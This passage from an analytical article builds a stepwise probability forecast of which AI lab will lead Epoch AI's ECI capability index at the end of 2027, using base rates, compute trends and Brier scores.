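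Both commentators could be right if OpenAI stays level for now and later runs short of money. But Pejic's claim that cash often translates linearly into better models is too strong, as Meta's and xAI's results show. Neither commentator gave a date, a measure or a probability, so nobody can score these predictions.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

The following forecast avoids those problems, although several of its numbers are judgements. It predicts which lab will have the publicly available model with the highest ECI score on 31 December 2027, based on the data Epoch AI will have published a month later. The extra month gives Epoch AI time to test models released in December. If two labs tie, each gets half the credit.

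The rule also has to cover models that a company withdraws. 商傳媒 reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June 2026, and that it became available again on 1 July. For this forecast, a model counts only if customers can use it on the final day.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Any other lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 53% | 28% | 19% | – |
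| Present gap | 49% | 37% | 14% | – |
| Compute | 41% | 41% | 18% | – |
| Other labs | 37% | 37% | 16% | 10% |
| Trend breaks | 34% | 34% | 19% | 13% |

**Base rates.** Between February 2024 and August 2026, the lab that led the ECI at the end of a month was also leading a year later in 9 of 19 cases, all of them with OpenAI ahead. In the six cases that began with Anthropic or Google ahead, another company led a year later. This record therefore supports forecasting OpenAI more than it supports forecasting the current leader. From the end of GPT-4's long run to early September 2026, OpenAI led on 73% of days, Anthropic on 23% and Google on 4%. But OpenAI's rivals are stronger now than they were in 2024, so the first row averages those shares with an even three-way split.

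**Present gap.** OpenAI and Anthropic were level in November. Google was three points behind in October, and its rivals have released better models since, so the calculation uses a gap of five points. If all three labs improve at the same average rate, with independent monthly shocks of 1.2 points, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 45% chance of leading after thirteen months, and Google has a 9% chance. The second row averages these figures with those in the first row. Someone who thinks the history is irrelevant would use these figures without averaging them.

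Doubling the size of the shocks for all three labs raises Google's chance of leading from 9% to 19%. Google's past results have varied about twice as much as the frontier, so 9% is probably too low.

**Compute.** If Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute keeps growing at recent rates, they will be about level by the third quarter of 2027. OpenAI set most of its records while it had more compute than Anthropic, so the third row moves six points from OpenAI to Anthropic. It also moves two points from each company to Google, because Google could give its lab a larger share of its chips.

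**Other labs.** The ECI lead passed from one lab to another ten times up to September 2026, and no lab outside the top three took it, though one still could. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate such a chance, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. The coding panel's 9.5% for unlisted companies is similar. The fourth row sets aside 10% for these labs and reduces the other probabilities in proportion.

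Reasoning models broke the trend in September 2024, changing both the pace of progress and the leading lab. With one such break in less than four years, a forecaster might expect about a one-in-four chance of another before the end of 2027. If another comes, today's gaps between labs may matter little. The last row therefore gives a one-in-four weight to a second forecast, in which outsiders have a 20% chance of leading and the top three split the remaining 80% equally.

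The resulting forecast gives OpenAI and Anthropic a 34% chance each. If those probabilities are exactly right, the forecast will have an average Brier score of 0.72, hardly better than the 0.75 from giving each of the four outcomes 25%. The steps make the forecast easier to correct, but they add little accuracy this far ahead.

The same method would give a different forecast for Arena. It would start with Google ahead and OpenAI well behind, because OpenAI hasn't won any of the fifteen monthly markets.

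### What would change the forecast

New scores should move the forecast more as the deadline approaches. If Anthropic led OpenAI by five points at the end of June 2027, the wandering-gap formula would give it an 88% chance of still being ahead of OpenAI six months later. With a one-point lead, the chance would be 59%.

Evidence about research speed could matter earlier. If METR assessed OpenAI as it did Anthropic, finding a much smaller speed-up would be a reason to favour Anthropic, and finding a larger one would be a reason to favour OpenAI.

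Money and chips would affect which lab leads if the labs' relative shares of them changed. OpenAI could fail to raise enough money in 2027, or raise so much that it regains its advantage in compute. Google could stop renting chips to Anthropic and give them to its own lab, which would help one contender and hurt another. A general chip shortage would probably slow all three labs but change their order less.

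A new training method should shift the forecast towards the lab that found it, but the shift should be smaller if other labs can easily copy the method. Prices after the releases of Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 show the risk of changing a forecast too much because of one release. A government order or a safety problem could also decide the result by keeping a lab's best model off the market, even if that lab still had the best technology.

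### Safer and riskier predictions

Some predictions about the end of 2027 deserve much more confidence than a prediction that any one company will lead. The worked forecast gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a combined 87% chance of leading. If that figure is right, a forecast of only whether one of the three will lead has an average Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. An American leader is also a fairly safe prediction, given how far behind the best Chinese models have been.

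Forecasting that a particular lab will be the sole leader several years from now is much riskier. If one lab were five points ahead of its closest rival today, and both continued with the same average pace and monthly shocks, the rival would have a 35% chance of being ahead in five years. With several rivals, today's leader could easily have less than an even chance of being first and still be the most likely lab to lead. A confident forecast would need evidence that having a lead helps a lab extend it, and the public scores of 2026 don't show that among the top labs.

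Forecasting the size of the gap between companies is sometimes more useful than forecasting which one will lead. Kalshi (2024) filed terms for a contract on how far apart the best OpenAI and Google models would be on Arena's scale. With the same monthly shocks, Anthropic and OpenAI have about a two-in-three chance of ending 2027 within six ECI points of each other, or about five months of progress. A business that can tolerate a five-month delay could use that estimate to choose a supplier without predicting which company will be first.
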